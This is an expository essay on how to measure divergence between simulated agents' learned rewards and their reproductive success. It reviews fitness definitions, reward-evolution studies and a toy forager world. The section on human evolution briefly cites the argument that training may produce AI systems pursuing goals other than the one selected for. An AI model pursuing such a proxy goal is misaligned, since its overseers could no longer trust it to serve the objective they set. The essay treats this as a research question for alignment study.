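# Measuring when simulated evolving agents stop tracking reproductive success

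## Selection, learning and culture in a simulated population

An evolutionary simulation is a computer program that keeps a population of simple agents, lets some of them reproduce, removes others, and runs for many generations. In the late 1980s researchers began building versions in which the agents also learn during their lives, and soon afterwards versions in which they pass on what they have learned. In such a population, inherited traits change between generations, each agent's habits change during its life, and the behaviours available to copy change as agents add new ones. These changes can favour different behaviour. For example, selection may favour traits that lead to more offspring, while the agents learn to get more of something else, such as a pleasant taste, and copy neighbours' behaviour that produces it. *Divergence* is the gap between what the agents' behaviour achieves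 or aims at and the quantity that determines which agents reproduce.

### The three processes

The outermost process works on genomes. A *genome* here is a list of values that an agent receives at birth and keeps unchanged until it dies. In *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action*, Kanagawa and Doya (2024) gave each agent a genome of just two numbers. The agents look for food in a walled arena. Each piece of food adds one unit of energy, and living and moving use about 0.002 to 0.003 units per step. At every step, an agent has a small chance of producing a child, which rises with its energy, and a small chance of dying, which rises as its energy falls or it ages. The child takes 40 per cent of its parent's energy and a copy of the two numbers with random noise added as mutation. The program does not rank the agents, but numbers that lead to more births become more common. Ten million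 steps allow 300 to 400 generations.

In this program the two numbers determine what the agent finds rewarding. At each step it receives

reward = w_food × (food eaten) + 0.01 × w_act × (strength of movement),

where w_food and w_act are the inherited numbers. This signal is the *inner reward*, the quantity that an agent learns to increase during its life. What it learns is a *policy*, a rule that turns what the agent senses into what it does. A small neural network holds the policy. The network starts out random in every newborn, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts it every 1,024 steps so that actions followed by more reward become likelier. When the agent dies, its policy goes with it. The two weights stay fixed for life, so learning alters how an agent behaves and leaves alone what it finds rewarding.

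In all five runs of the basic experiment, the weight on food started near zero and almost always ended positive. Movement uses energy, so one would expect selection to make it slightly unpleasant, and in three runs it did. In the other two, the final weight on movement was large and positive, so those agents earned reward by using energy. Kanagawa and Doya guess that this gets newborns moving before their first meal but makes their foraging wasteful later.

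Learning can affect which genomes spread even when what is learned is not inherited. Hinton and Nowlan (1987) showed this in *How Learning Can Guide Evolution* with a deliberately extreme case. Their agents have 20 possible neural connections. Each gene either fixes one connection as present or absent, or leaves it open for the agent to set by guessing. Only one of the 2^20 settings (about a million) works, and near misses add no fitness, so without learning, selection cannot favor partly correct genomes. But an agent with ten open connections faces only 1,024 combinations, and it gets 1,000 guesses. If it succeeds on guess g, its fitness is 1 + 19 × (1,000 − g)/1,000. Agents whose fixed genes are right tend to succeed, and those with fewer open genes succeed sooner, so correct genes accumulate.

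In some programs, offspring inherit what their parents learned. Bai, Cheng and Jin (2023), in their survey *Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning*, call these methods Lamarckian and distinguish them from Darwinian methods, in which learned parameters start afresh in each generation. Anyone who measures divergence has to know which design is in use, because under a Lamarckian one a habit can pass from parent to offspring without any gene for it.

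Belew (1990), in *Evolution, Learning, and Culture*, replicated Hinton and Nowlan's simulation and added a very simple form of cultural copying: once an agent found the right setting, some members of the next generation received a better chance of guessing each connection correctly. The population then found the solution sooner but stalled short of the genetic optimum, because agents that guess well do nearly as well as agents born with the answer, so selection only weakly favors the latter. The advantage helped less when given to two random members of the next generation than when given to the successful agent's own offspring, but it helped more when given to sixteen random members.

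Marriott and Chebib (2014), in *The Effect of Social Learning on Individual Learning and Evolution*, stored culture separately from genes. Each agent has a genome and a second list in the same format, the memome. Both lists hold plans for a day of 50 time units, covering which sites to gather resources from, where to search at each site, and how much time to spend on reproducing, learning or meeting others. The memome starts as a copy of the genome, and only the memome determines behaviour. An agent can revise its memome by trial, or it can join a gathering where each agent contributes its five best plans and leaves with the best five in the pool. The genome does not change during an agent's life and passes, with mutations, to any offspring.

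Belew ranks evolution as the slowest process, culture as the next and individual learning as the fastest. This ranking is right for a single adjustment, but it is a poor guide to how far each process takes a population. Marriott and Chebib ran populations of 50 agents for 1,500 days, long enough for a population to turn over about fifteen times. By the end, the best agents gathered 48 of a possible 50 resources a day in populations with copying, 45 with individual learning alone and 34 with neither. An agent that copies builds on the progress of others instead of starting again from its genome, as an agent that learns alone does.

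The same experiment contains a small, clear case of divergence. Time spent on reproducing raises an agent's chance of becoming a parent, and in the populations with copying the genomes came to include more of it, about 1.6 units a day on average, but it declined in the memomes. Marriott and Chebib explain that reproducing helps a genome spread but not a copied plan, which spreads according to the resources it yields. The agents' behaviour therefore drifted away from what their genes specified. This drift could not shrink the population, because the program holds it at 50 whatever the agents do, but it could in a world where births depend on behaviour.

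### Reward, fitness and proxy

The *selection objective* is the quantity that determines which agents leave copies in the outer process. Hinton and Nowlan wrote theirs as a formula, whereas Kanagawa and Doya's follows from the rules of birth and death and is not written into the code as a goal. *Fitness* is an agent's success as measured by that quantity. In a world with births and deaths, this means counting offspring, but there are several ways to count them, and they can give different results.

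Abrantes, Abrantes and Oliehoek (2020), in *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning*, call an agent's inner reward aligned with evolution when maximising it also maximises the agent's fitness. Selection pushes rewards towards this alignment, but on their account the reward that best serves fitness keeps changing, because each agent's environment includes other agents that are also evolving and learning.

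A difference between reward and fitness is not always a fault, though. In *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) put learning agents in a small grid world where only eating raised fitness, and searched 3,240 possible reward functions for the one that produced the highest fitness. The best one penalised thirst as well as hunger, because a thirsty agent in that world cannot eat, and it beat every reward based on fitness events alone. Relief from thirst is a *proxy* here, meaning something agents pursue that went with reproductive success while it was being selected. When a learner has a limited lifetime, pursuing a proxy can raise its fitness more than pursuing fitness directly, and the proxy becomes a problem only if it stops going with reproductive success.

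Since reward and policy are separate objects, a researcher can also recombine them. In *Habitats*, Bolouri, Mehenni and Toyama (2026) evolve only the reward functions, train a policy on each, and then score every policy under every reward. An individual survives if its policy scores best under its own reward and also beats random behaviour. It can fail because a policy trained on another reward can score higher. This survival rule is also a selection objective, although no agent has children in any biological sense.

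The outer process can also be a training loop instead of simulated evolution, as in *meta-learning*, where the loop shapes an agent that itself learns. *Artificial Generational Intelligence* (Cook, Lu and colleagues, 2024) uses a common arrangement in which training on many tasks sets the weights of a neural network that carries an internal state from one moment to the next. The weights are then frozen, and the agent adapts to a new task only by updating that state. The frozen weights correspond to the genome and the changing state to lifetime learning. Cook and colleagues also add copying, in which each new generation watches the best performer of the previous one and then has to do the task alone. All the generations share the same weights, so whatever accumulates is cultural rather than genetic.

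### Why measure divergence, and why in a simulation

Interest in divergence comes largely from an argument about human evolution. According to this argument, natural selection shaped humans by keeping genes that left copies, yet humans pursue many other things, so a training process that selects AI systems for one thing may likewise produce systems that pursue another. The comparison is disputed. Theory gives some reason to expect a gap in the biological case. In *Alignment by Socialization*, Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026) note that natural selection need not favour preferences that directly maximise expected fitness, particularly when a whole population faces the same risk or when agents have limited information. Measurements are still needed to establish how large the gap is, when it opens and what causes it.

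A simulated world is better suited than human history to measuring when agents stop tracking reproductive success. It is a set of numbers in a computer, so a researcher can save it, run it again, and change one factor. Nobody can do this with human history, which happened only once.

Le (2026), in *The forces at hand*, shows why this control is useful. Earlier simulations had suggested that copying makes selection favour genes left open to learning, because populations with copying finished with more of them. Le rebuilt Hinton and Nowlan's world with separate controls for how much agents rely on copying and how often the right answer changes, and measured selection directly, as the slope of fitness against the number of open genes in each generation. When the answer never changed, that slope was negative in all 132 runs, however much the agents copied. Copying had made open genes less of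 a disadvantage without making them an advantage, so more of them remained by chance. When the answer did change and agents could not copy, populations mostly lost the answer altogether. Selection came to favour open genes only where the answer changed often enough and copying was strong enough. Counting open genes at the end of a run could not have distinguished these cases.

Le fixed the random seeds, the starting values from which a program generates its chance events, but repeating a run exactly also requires the same version of the numerical software, because the random numbers differ between versions. A rerun can show only that a cause is enough to produce an effect in that simulated world, not whether the same cause was at work in human prehistory.

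### A toy world of foragers

The world below is an illustration, invented to give the measures something simple to act on.

Foragers live on a plain where fruit grows. Each inherits a single number, the strength of its liking for sweet taste, and passes it to its children with small mutations. A forager's inner reward is the sweetness it tastes multiplied by this number. Newborns learn where sweet things grow by wandering and tasting. Foragers get energy from food, use it to stay alive and have children, and die when they run out. The selection objective is the number of surviving offspring.

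Foragers also prepare food using recipes, which are ways of treating what they find on the plain. Any forager can copy a recipe from any other, related or not, and keeps it if the dish tastes sweeter than what it made before. The recipes available for copying at a given time make up the *cultural pool*, and a recipe can stay there long after its inventor has died.

At first every sweet dish is made from ripe fruit, which is full of energy, so sweetness is a good proxy for energy. Foragers with a strong liking for sweetness search harder for fruit, eat better and raise more children, so the liking spreads.

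Then a forager steeps a certain leaf in water and gets a drink that is far sweeter than any fruit but contains no energy. Within a generation most foragers have copied the recipe, because they judge recipes only by sweetness, and this one is the sweetest in the pool. They spend their days gathering leaves, taste more sweetness than their ancestors did, and raise fewer children. Only the cultural pool has changed. Their genomes are the same, they learn as well as before, and the physical world has not changed, since the leaf has always grown on the plain.

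Selection will now begin to work against a strong liking for sweetness, but it needs many generations to have much effect, while a new recipe spreads in only a few days. Some of Kanagawa and Doya's agents also lived among nutrient-poor or poisonous food, but they could sense it as a separate kind and inherited a separate reward weight for it. Selection could therefore in principle lower the value of one food without lowering the other, although the weights for the less important foods evolved less stably. A forager has a single weight for sweetness from any source, so selection cannot make the leaf less attractive without making fruit less attractive too. Learning cannot correct this either, because energy does not enter the inner reward.

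## Which measure of reproductive success counts as the objective

Suppose a run of wet years makes fruit plentiful on the foragers' plain. The foragers who spend their days on the leaf drink now leave 1.2 surviving children each, up from 1.0 among their ancestors, and the few who never copied the recipe leave 1.5. Each forager has a single parent, so 1.0 would keep the population steady. The drinkers' numbers grow by a fifth every generation, but their share of the population shrinks, and each of them could have raised more children by avoiding the leaf. Both the size and the sign of their "divergence from fitness" depend on which measure of reproductive success we use.

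### Six things to count

Biologists use the word fitness for several quantities. Smith, Doulcier and colleagues, in *Why there are so many definitions of fitness in models*, trace much of this variety to the difference between a model's inputs and the results derived from them. A modeller typically assigns short-term chances of survival and reproduction, then derives a longer-term outcome, such as whether a new type will spread, and both kinds of quantity are called fitness.

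*Realized fitness* is the number of offspring n that an agent actually leaves. It is the easiest measure to obtain, since a program can log every birth, but it depends heavily on luck. It is also a poor explanation of reproductive success. Takacs and Bourrat (2021) point out that if fitness is only realized fitness, then "fitter organisms leave more offspring" just means that organisms that leave more offspring leave more offspring.

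*Expected offspring* averages the luck away:

W = E[n],

the mean number of surviving offspring over one complete life, for agents of a given type in a given environment. If agents give birth at a constant rate b and die at a constant rate d, they live for 1/d time steps on average, so W = b/d. In a simulation, a researcher can estimate W by rerunning the same world with many random seeds. Even a known W leaves a lot to chance. Smith and colleagues cite a result that the geneticist J. B. S. Haldane derived in 1927 for a stable population in which everyone else has W = 1. A single new mutant with W = 1 + s escapes early extinction with a probability of only about 2s, so a mutant with a 5 per cent advantage disappears about nine times in ten.

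*Lineage growth* is the rate at which a line of descendants expands per unit of time, not per life. With constant rates,

r = b − d,

and a line that starts with y(0) members has y(0) × e^(rt) after time t. Agents with b = 0.2 and d = 0.1 leave two offspring each, and their line grows at a rate of 0.1. Agents with b = 0.4 and d = 0.25 leave only 1.6 each, but their line grows faster, at 0.15, because their generations are shorter. When conditions change from one generation to the next, a line's size depends on the product of its successive W values, and the average that describes long-run growth is the geometric mean:

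G = (W₁ × W₂ × … × W_T)^(1/T).

*Relative gene frequency* is a share of the population. If a proportion p of the agents carry some gene, the expected proportion in the next generation is

p(t + 1) = p(t) × w / w̄,

where w is the carriers' fitness and w̄ the population's average. Only the ratio matters, so halving everyone's offspring changes nothing. Smith and colleagues see this as a key limitation of models that assign relative fitness: the modeller sets the population size from outside, and it will not fall however low fitness drops. Marriott and Chebib's world, with its constant 50 agents, has the same blind spot.

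*Population size* has the opposite one. If generations do not overlap,

N(t + 1) = W̄ × N(t),

where W̄ is the average number of surviving offspring per agent. A rising N is compatible with any pattern of winners and losers inside the population.

*Inclusive fitness* credits an agent with its effects on relatives. The biologist W. D. Hamilton, who introduced it in 1964, began with an agent's own offspring, removed whatever it owed to its social surroundings, and added the offspring it had caused others to gain or lose, weighted by relatedness. Wild and West (2026), in *Inclusive fitness and folk inclusive fitness*, express this as

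W_IF = w̄ + (β₀ + β₁ρ) × Δz.

Here Δz is how far the agent's behaviour departs from the average, β₀ is the effect of that departure on its own reproductive success, β₁ is the effect on its social partner's, and ρ is their relatedness. If helping reduces the helper's offspring by C and increases the partner's by B, selection favours more help when ρB > C, which is Hamilton's rule. If a forager gives up one child so that a relative with ρ = 0.5 can raise three more, the birth log shows one fewer child for the forager, but its inclusive fitness rises by 0.5 × 3 − 1 = 0.5.

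Hamilton's inclusive fitness excludes the help an agent receives because the same child would otherwise count twice, once for the helper and once for the parent. The biologist Lutz Fromhage and colleagues have proposed including that help, in a measure they call folk inclusive fitness. Wild and West reply that this measure does not by itself predict the direction of selection. They also argue that its proponents misread Hamilton, because his sum excludes only departures from the average social environment and keeps the ordinary level of help and competition. An experimenter cannot tell from a birth log whose help produced which child, so measuring inclusive fitness directly means rerunning the world with the help removed.

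### Two habitats and two rankings

These quantities can rank the same strategies in opposite orders. *Geometric‐Mean Fitness Does Not Correspond to Long‐Term Survival Probability* (Okabe, Yoshimura and Ito, 2025) simulates parents who divide their offspring between two habitats. In the risky habitat, numbers multiply by 1.2 in two-thirds of generations, on average, and by 0.7 in the rest. In the safe habitat, they always multiply by 0.98.

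| Share of offspring in the risky habitat | Arithmetic mean growth per generation | Geometric mean growth per generation |
|---|---|---|
| 100 per cent | 1.033 | 1.0027 |
| 85 per cent | 1.025 | 1.0035 |

Parents who put everything into the risky habitat have more offspring on average, but a typical line of theirs grows about 14-fold over 1,000 generations, compared with about 33-fold for parents who keep 15 per cent in the safe habitat. Keeping some in the safe habitat is *bet-hedging*, which *Short‐term insurance versus long‐term bet‐hedging strategies as adaptations to variable environments* defines as a strategy that raises the geometric mean while lowering the arithmetic mean. From the same data, an experimenter would report that the hedgers had diverged from the objective if it was expected offspring, but that the parents who take the larger risk had diverged if it was lineage growth.

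Okabe and colleagues found that the geometric mean is not always the right measure for long horizons. The division of offspring that gave a population the best chance of surviving depended on how many generations ahead they looked. In other runs, they held the geometric mean at 0.95 and changed only the size of the fluctuations, and the proportion of populations alive after 100 generations still varied. They also held the arithmetic mean at 1.005, which suggests growth. Under the more variable settings, almost every population died out, but a few survivors grew large enough to keep the average population size rising. Averaging population size across repeated runs can therefore hide widespread extinction.

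Smith and colleagues find a similar split in a model of plants whose seeds can either sprout or wait in the soil. In a constant climate, the best strategy is to always sprout. If some years have droughts, a seed line that always sprouts dies out in the first one, so maximising long-run growth requires leaving some seeds in the soil. When they instead selected for the probability that a new type takes over the whole population, the plants evolved to leave even more seeds in the soil.

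### Explicit scores and the Numeric Fitness experiments

When the program contains an explicit score, like Hinton and Nowlan's formula, a researcher can look up each agent's exact score. In a world like Kanagawa and Doya's, where agents breed and die without one, the researcher has to estimate which traits lead to more descendants. But an explicit score determines the selection objective only if nothing else affects which agents leave copies, and often something else does.

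*Self-replicating artificial neural networks give rise to universal evolutionary dynamics* describes a mixed case. The agents are neural networks that copy themselves, and the program sets each network's fertility by its accuracy at a classification task. Copying introduces errors, however, and some of the copies are not valid networks. The expected number of surviving offspring is therefore

N × f × V,

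where N is the population size, f is the network's share of total fertility and V is the probability that a copy of it works. A network with twice a rival's fertility and a third of its copying reliability leaves fewer descendants. Someone who looked only at accuracy would conclude that the population was drifting away from its objective.

The gap can open even when every copy works. Frans and Witkowski (2021), in *Population-Based Evolution Optimizes a Meta-Learning Objective*, built a world they call Numeric Fitness, in which a genome is a pair of numbers, X and R. The score is X and nothing else. R sets how far a child's X can land from its parent's:

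new X = X + (normal noise) × 1.05^R
new R = R + (normal noise).

A high R makes a genome's children vary more in X. It does not benefit the genome itself, and it does not improve the average child, because the noise is as likely to lower X as to raise it.

Frans and Witkowski compared three ways of running this world. In the population-based version, many genomes coexist, each with a share of the population. Every generation, the shares shrink by 25 to 100 per cent depending on rank, and any genome whose share falls below one in a thousand is removed. Genomes with larger shares produce more of the 1,000 offspring. In the greedy version, only the best genome survives, and all 1,000 offspring are its mutants. A control version ranks all genomes as equal, so only chance operates.

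R rose steadily in the population-based version and showed no significant trend in the other two. The greedy version scored higher at first, but the population-based version overtook it and kept improving at an increasing rate. R rises when several lines compete because the highest-scoring children come disproportionately from parents with a high R, and they inherit it. In the greedy version, all the children have the same parent, so differences in R among them have not yet affected X, and the program keeps the child with the best X regardless of its R.

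So the program scored X, but selection in the coexisting population also favoured lines that could produce better descendants. Frans and Witkowski illustrate this with two imaginary genomes. Red scores higher than Blue, but half of Red's offspring carry lethal mutations, so Blue's descendants eventually take over. An experimenter who treated the written score as the selection objective would be right about the greedy program, but wrong about the coexisting population, which has the same score, and about Red and Blue. The objective therefore includes the way the program chooses survivors as well as the scoring formula.

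### Rewards built from inclusive fitness

Instead of letting an inner reward evolve, a designer can try to write one that matches fitness, and must then decide which fitness. Rosseau, Avalos and Nowé (2025), in *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors*, give each learning agent an abstract genotype, a list of gene values. The similarity h between two agents is the fraction of positions at which their lists agree. They then propose three rewards for worlds with births and deaths:

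- The longevity reward adds up h over the distinct genotypes alive at each time step, however many agents carry each one.
- The combined reward adds up h over all the agents alive at each time step.
- The replication reward is the change in that second sum since the previous step, so a newborn adds its h and a death subtracts it.

In a world of five agents, three share one genotype and the other two share a second genotype with h = 0.5. An agent with the first genotype gets a longevity reward of 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 per step and a combined reward of 3 + 1 = 4. If one of the three carriers of its genotype dies and nothing else happens, the longevity reward stays at 1.5, the combined reward falls to 3, and the replication reward for that step is −1.

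The differences grow over time. Summed over a whole run without discounting, replication rewards equal the final weighted head count minus the initial one, so early and late births count equally if the child is alive at the end. The combined reward counts every step that every relative lives, which favours early births and long lives. Under the longevity reward, one surviving copy is worth as much as a thousand, except that extra copies make it more likely that at least one survives. An agent could follow any one of the three rewards perfectly and diverge from the other two.

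Rosseau and colleagues propose the three for future work and have not run them. They note that their combined reward corresponds to the one Abrantes and colleagues used in 2020. They did test a simpler inclusive reward, an agent's own payoff plus h times its opponent's. The tests used prisoner's dilemmas, games in which each player does better by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. The 64 agents, one for each possible genotype of six two-valued genes, learned to cooperate with opponents whose similarity to them exceeded the ratio of cooperation's cost to its benefit, as Hamilton's rule predicts. Without the inclusive term, they all defected.

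All three proposed rewards also credit an agent for relatives who thrive for reasons unrelated to its actions. This is harmless in a learning signal, because credit that no action can change gives the agent no reason to act differently. But using these rewards to measure success would bring back the double counting that Hamilton removed, since one child would be counted again for every relative.

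### Human numbers and children forgone

A well-known disagreement about humans also depends on which count is used. *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* (Cannell, 2023) responds to a version of the argument from human evolution in which a sudden gain in capability makes humans stop tracking reproductive success. Cannell takes evolution's objective to be something like the number of copies of a species' genes. By this standard evolution succeeded spectacularly with humans, who score more than 10,000 if a typical great ape species scores 1. For Cannell, failure would have been a species that became too intelligent to reproduce and died out, and there is no such species in the archaeological record.

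The writer TsviBT objected in the comments that evolution promotes genes that raise their relative frequency, not gene count, and that people plainly fail to raise the relative frequency of their genes "given the opportunities available to them", often knowingly. TsviBT supported this with a thought experiment. Carriers of gene A reproduce slightly more than non-carriers, but every copy of A in the species slightly lowers everyone's reproduction. Gene B has the opposite effects. A spreads to the whole species even if the species then goes extinct, and B vanishes. For example, if A multiplies its carriers' offspring by 1.05 but reduces everyone's by 10 per cent once all carry it, each individual ends up with 0.945 offspring, and the population shrinks in every generation from then on. Cannell answered that a gene like A can fail in the long run, and that selection among larger groups works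 against it. TsviBT thought that such selection had contributed very little to the design of humans compared with selection within the species.

Cannell and TsviBT continued the debate in a dialogue, *Are humans misaligned with evolution?* (2023). Cannell argued that individual failures to reproduce are not evidence of misalignment, because in many species only a small fraction of individuals reproduce and selection depends on the rest failing. Cannell also argued that any mismatch between brains and fitness must have had small effects, because the human population has soared over the roughly 10,000 years that human brains have been steering the world. TsviBT replied that the relevant question is whether a person who tried to have more children would have had them. TsviBT thought the answer was obviously yes for many people, since they use contraception when they could raise a child, and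 few men show much interest in donating sperm. The large population may be a by-product of technology, which people develop for their own reasons and which happens to keep more of them alive. Cannell pointed to men who go to great lengths to donate sperm, some of them committing felonies. TsviBT accepted most of these as real cases of pursuing fitness but thought them very rare.

Neither side's evidence bears on the other's claim, because a population can grow for centuries while most of its members have fewer children than they could, as the drinkers on the plain do. Cannell's test is also very coarse. In a simulation it would detect only a collapse, and in a program that holds the population constant it could never detect anything. TsviBT's test is more sensitive, but it needs a figure for how many offspring an agent could have had. That figure is the basis of the fitness shortfall, a measure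 with its own difficulties.

During the dialogue, TsviBT came to doubt part of the original framing, arguing that evolution does not plan and so has no utility function, in the sense of preferences about how the long-run future should go. On this view, one cannot strictly say that humans are misaligned with evolution. TsviBT proposed the term "selection-misalignment" for cases where a process selects strongly for one thing and produces an agent that tries to achieve another. Cannell disagreed, arguing that evolutionary algorithms optimise a fitness function that a programmer chose, and that natural selection does the same with physics in place of the programmer. TsviBT's revision matters little for measurement, because an experimenter needs a rule that determines who leaves copies, and a simulation has one whether or not it is called a utility function.

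### Whether fitness is a target at all

Kaj Sotala, another participant in the debate about AI and evolution, goes further and denies that fitness is what selection selects for. Sotala imagines a breeder who likes pale moths and starts with 100 moths, which carry 120 copies of a gene for pale colour and 80 of a gene for dark colour. The breeder lets mainly the pale moths breed. The next generation has 5,400 copies of the pale gene and 2,600 of the dark one, which gives fitnesses of 45 and 32.5. The breeder was selecting for paleness, and the two fitnesses measure how strongly, so it would be odd to say that the breeder was selecting for fitness. The arithmetic would be the same if hungry birds did the selecting instead of the breeder.

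What selection favours also changes. Some bacteria make a toxin and its antidote, which helps them while most of their neighbours are vulnerable. Once every survivor is immune, making the toxin wastes energy. After the toxin disappears, making the antidote does too, and when both are gone the cycle can begin again. According to Sotala, evolution shaped humans to care about particular things, such as sex, children and status, and they mostly still do.

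A commenter conceded that "fitness is the objective" is loose shorthand but rejected the inference from the moths. Wild moth populations change towards whichever colour helps them survive and reproduce, so survival and reproduction are closer to what is being optimised than any colour is. With a breeder, the preference for pale moths comes first and determines which moths are fit. The commenter added that the worry about AI requires only drives whose consequences change when circumstances do, not a single fixed objective.

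The commenter seems right about the direction of causation, at least for worlds where selection happens through births and deaths. Sotala's point is still useful because it distinguishes foragers that no longer maximise surviving offspring from foragers that no longer pursue what they evolved to pursue. The first can happen without the second, as with the leaf drinkers, who like sweetness exactly as much as their ancestors did.

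### What the experimenter has to fix

An experimenter first has to choose whether to measure the success of a gene, an agent, a line of descent or a whole population. The choice should follow from how the program makes copies. If the program copies whole genomes, success per agent or per line is the natural measure, and total population size is a separate outcome to report alongside it.

The time horizon needs the same care. A child that dies one step after birth is included in a count of births but not in a count of adults, and a genome like Red does well when children are counted but not when grandchildren are. Even the unit of time can change the result. *Quantifying microbial fitness in high-throughput experiments* (Fink and Manhart, 2026) compares two standard ways of scoring a mutant microbe against its ancestor over one round of growth. Both measure growth on a logarithmic scale, but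 one subtracts the ancestor's growth from the mutant's and the other divides the mutant's by the ancestor's. If one mutant grows by 5.0 while its ancestor grows by 4.0, and another grows by 3.2 while its ancestor grows by 2.4, the first scores higher by subtraction (1.0 against 0.8) and the second by division (1.33 against 1.25). Fink and Manhart applied both methods to data from a long-running experiment with 12 populations of the bacterium *E. coli*. The methods agreed on the long-term trend but disagreed about the ranking at almost every time point, and about which population was the fittest overall.

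The last choice is between an absolute and a relative count. An absolute count can reveal that a population is declining, which a relative count cannot. A relative count shows which types are replacing which, but it needs a stated reference group. Fink and Manhart note that a mutant that grows exactly like its ancestor will still gain ground in a mixed culture if the other mutants do badly. For the foragers, a workable measure would be the expected absolute number of children per forager that survive to breeding age, averaged over many reruns from the same saved state. By that measure, the drinkers in the wet years leave more offspring than their ancestors did, but fewer than they could.

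## Comparing what agents are rewarded for with how well they reproduce

A count of surviving children measures how well the foragers are doing, but not what they have learned to pursue. Biologists have to infer an animal's goals from its behaviour, whereas an experimenter can look up a simulated agent's goals in its genome or code. David Ackley and Michael Littman built an early simulation that allowed this in 1991, in *Interactions between Learning and Evolution*. *Learning to Win, Lose and Cooperate through Reward Signal Evolution* (Muszyński, Hofmann and Wang, 2021) describes the design. Each agent inherits two neural networks. The evaluation network outputs a single number, the inner reward, and stays fixed for life. The action network chooses what the agent does, and learning adjusts it to earn more of that reward. An experimenter can therefore copy an agent's evaluation network, give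 it any situation as input, and read off how rewarding the agent would have found that situation.

An experimenter can rank the same behaviours by reward and by number of offspring to test whether the reward favours reproduction. The experimenter can also compare the agents with a control population that learns from a reward for reproduction, to estimate how many more offspring the agents could have had. Both methods are simplest when agents keep the rewards they inherit, and get harder if parents revise their rewards and pass the revisions on.

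### Ranking behaviours by reward and by offspring

Take one inherited reward function R and a set of policies. Run each policy π many times from the same saved state, with learning switched off, and record two averages:

V(π) = E[r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T]
W(π) = E[n]

Here r_t is the reward that R gives at step t, T is the agent's age at death, and n is its number of surviving offspring. A simple index of agreement between V and W is the share of policy pairs they rank in the same order.

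Suppose a forager in a wet year can spend its days in four ways:

| Behaviour | Lifetime sweetness (V) | Surviving children (W) |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly resting | 2 | 0.3 |
| Searching for fruit half the day | 6 | 0.9 |
| Searching for fruit all day | 10 | 1.5 |
| Gathering leaves for the drink | 40 | 1.2 |

Before anyone invents the drink, there are three behaviours and three pairs, and sweetness and children agree on all of them. With the drink there are six pairs, and they still agree on five. An index of 83 per cent sounds healthy, but the one disagreement is about which behaviour is best, and a forager that learns well will end up doing whatever is sweetest. A more useful figure is the number of offspring lost by following the reward to the top:

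L = max W(π) − W(π_R),

where π_R is the policy with the highest V. Here L = 1.5 − 1.2 = 0.3 children. A correlation across all behaviours would hide this loss, because it gives as much weight to behaviours that no competent learner would settle on.

Adding a constant to the reward at every step leaves the ranking of policies unchanged if every agent lives equally long, but it can change the ranking if lifespans vary, because it rewards agents for staying alive. The experimenter therefore has to compare rewards over whole lifetimes, since the weights in the genome alone don't determine the ranking.

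### The Habitats matrix

Habitats, the November 2026 system in which only the reward functions evolve, extends this comparison to a whole population. Bolouri and colleagues compute a matrix

F[i, j] = average total reward that policy i collects under reward j.

The diagonal entries F[i, i] show how well each policy does on the reward it was trained for, and the others show how well it does on rewards it never encountered in training. One reward might pay in thousands and another in hundredths, so they rescale each column:

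F̃[i, j] = (F[i, j] − min_k F[k, j]) / (max_k F[k, j] − min_k F[k, j]).

The best policy in each column now scores 1 and the worst scores 0. In the final populations, the diagonal, which holds each policy's score under its own reward, averaged 0.85 across four environments, so policies were usually at or near the top under their own rewards. In one run of a card-handling environment, a policy trained on a reward called *The Composite Arithmetic Solver* did so well under several other rewards that it displaced the policies trained on them.

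That takeover matters for measuring divergence, because it separates having a reward from being good at getting it. The Habitats matrix has no column for reproductive success, but an experimenter studying the foragers could add one and then split an agent's lost offspring into two parts:

W* − W(πᵢ) = [W* − W(π_best)] + [W(π_best) − W(πᵢ)].

W* is the most offspring that any policy attains, and π_best is the policy that scores highest under agent i's own reward. The first bracket is the loss caused by the reward, and the second is the loss caused by imperfect learning. The second can be negative, as it is for a forager that never masters the drink and keeps picking fruit. It tastes less sweetness than its neighbours but leaves 1.5 children instead of 1.2. Its brackets are 0.3 and −0.3, which add up to zero. It would look perfectly aligned with the selection objective if judged by offspring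 alone, although it has the same inner reward as everyone else.

A rescaled score of 1 in the matrix means that no policy in the current population did better, even if all of them did badly. Rescaling also magnifies trivial differences. Policies that leave 1.00, 1.01 and 1.02 children would score 0, 0.5 and 1, so the offspring column should stay in raw numbers of children. Bolouri and colleagues do not treat profiles from different generations as comparable, because the columns are the population's own rewards, which change every generation.

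Fixed outside goals avoid that last problem. Muszyński and colleagues used three of them in the video game Pong, where two paddles hit a ball back and forth. They divided the screen into three regions and assigned a reward of 0 or 1 to the ball being in each, which gives eight possible reward functions. They then scored agents trained on these functions by points won, points lost and time spent playing before a point was lost. The function selected for winning gave a reward of 1 when the ball had passed the opponent's paddle. The one selected for losing was zero everywhere, so an agent trained on it learns nothing and loses. An agent can therefore serve a goal well without pursuing it, and foragers on a sufficiently rich plain might have plenty of children whatever they found rewarding.

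### Fitness shortfall and a control population

The *fitness shortfall* is the difference between the reproductive success agents could attain with the means available to them and what they do attain:

S = W* − W.

This is the quantity that TsviBT's argument about contraception needed. W is easy to estimate by rerunning the world, but W* is rarely known, apart from special cases such as some meta-learning tasks with a Bayes-optimal baseline. The practical substitute is a control population with the same bodies, senses, learning algorithm and cultural pool, but with a reward for reproduction. The estimate is then

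Ŝ = W_control − W.

Abrantes and colleagues supply such a reward. While agent i is alive, it receives the same sum of genetic similarities h as in Rosseau and colleagues' combined reward:

rᵢ(t) = Σ h(i, j), summed over all agents j alive at the next step.

When it dies at time T, it receives one last payment for the future of its genes:

rᵢ(final) = Σ_{t ≥ T} γ^(t − T) × Σ h(i, j), with the inner sum over all agents j alive at time t.

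The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, keeps the total finite. Without the final reward, an agent would gain nothing from leaving its family in a good position. Computing the final reward exactly would mean running the world forward after every death, so Abrantes and colleagues estimate it from the expected future rewards of the dead agent's surviving relatives. No agent could compute its own reward, because that requires access to every genome in the world, but the program has that access.

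They tested the reward in a grid world with five genetically distinct founders. Agents gather food, can attack their neighbours, and copy themselves exactly once they have stored enough food. Their behaviour went through four phases. At first they attacked everyone they met. Then they became good enough at finding food to reproduce, and violence within families rose as relatives met more often. Next they learned to spare their relatives. Finally, old agents that could no longer reproduce let younger relatives kill them and take their food, which shortened the average lifespan and enlarged the population. A control population can therefore look strange, and an experimenter who assumed that agents serving their genes would live long lives would have mistaken the last phase for a failure.

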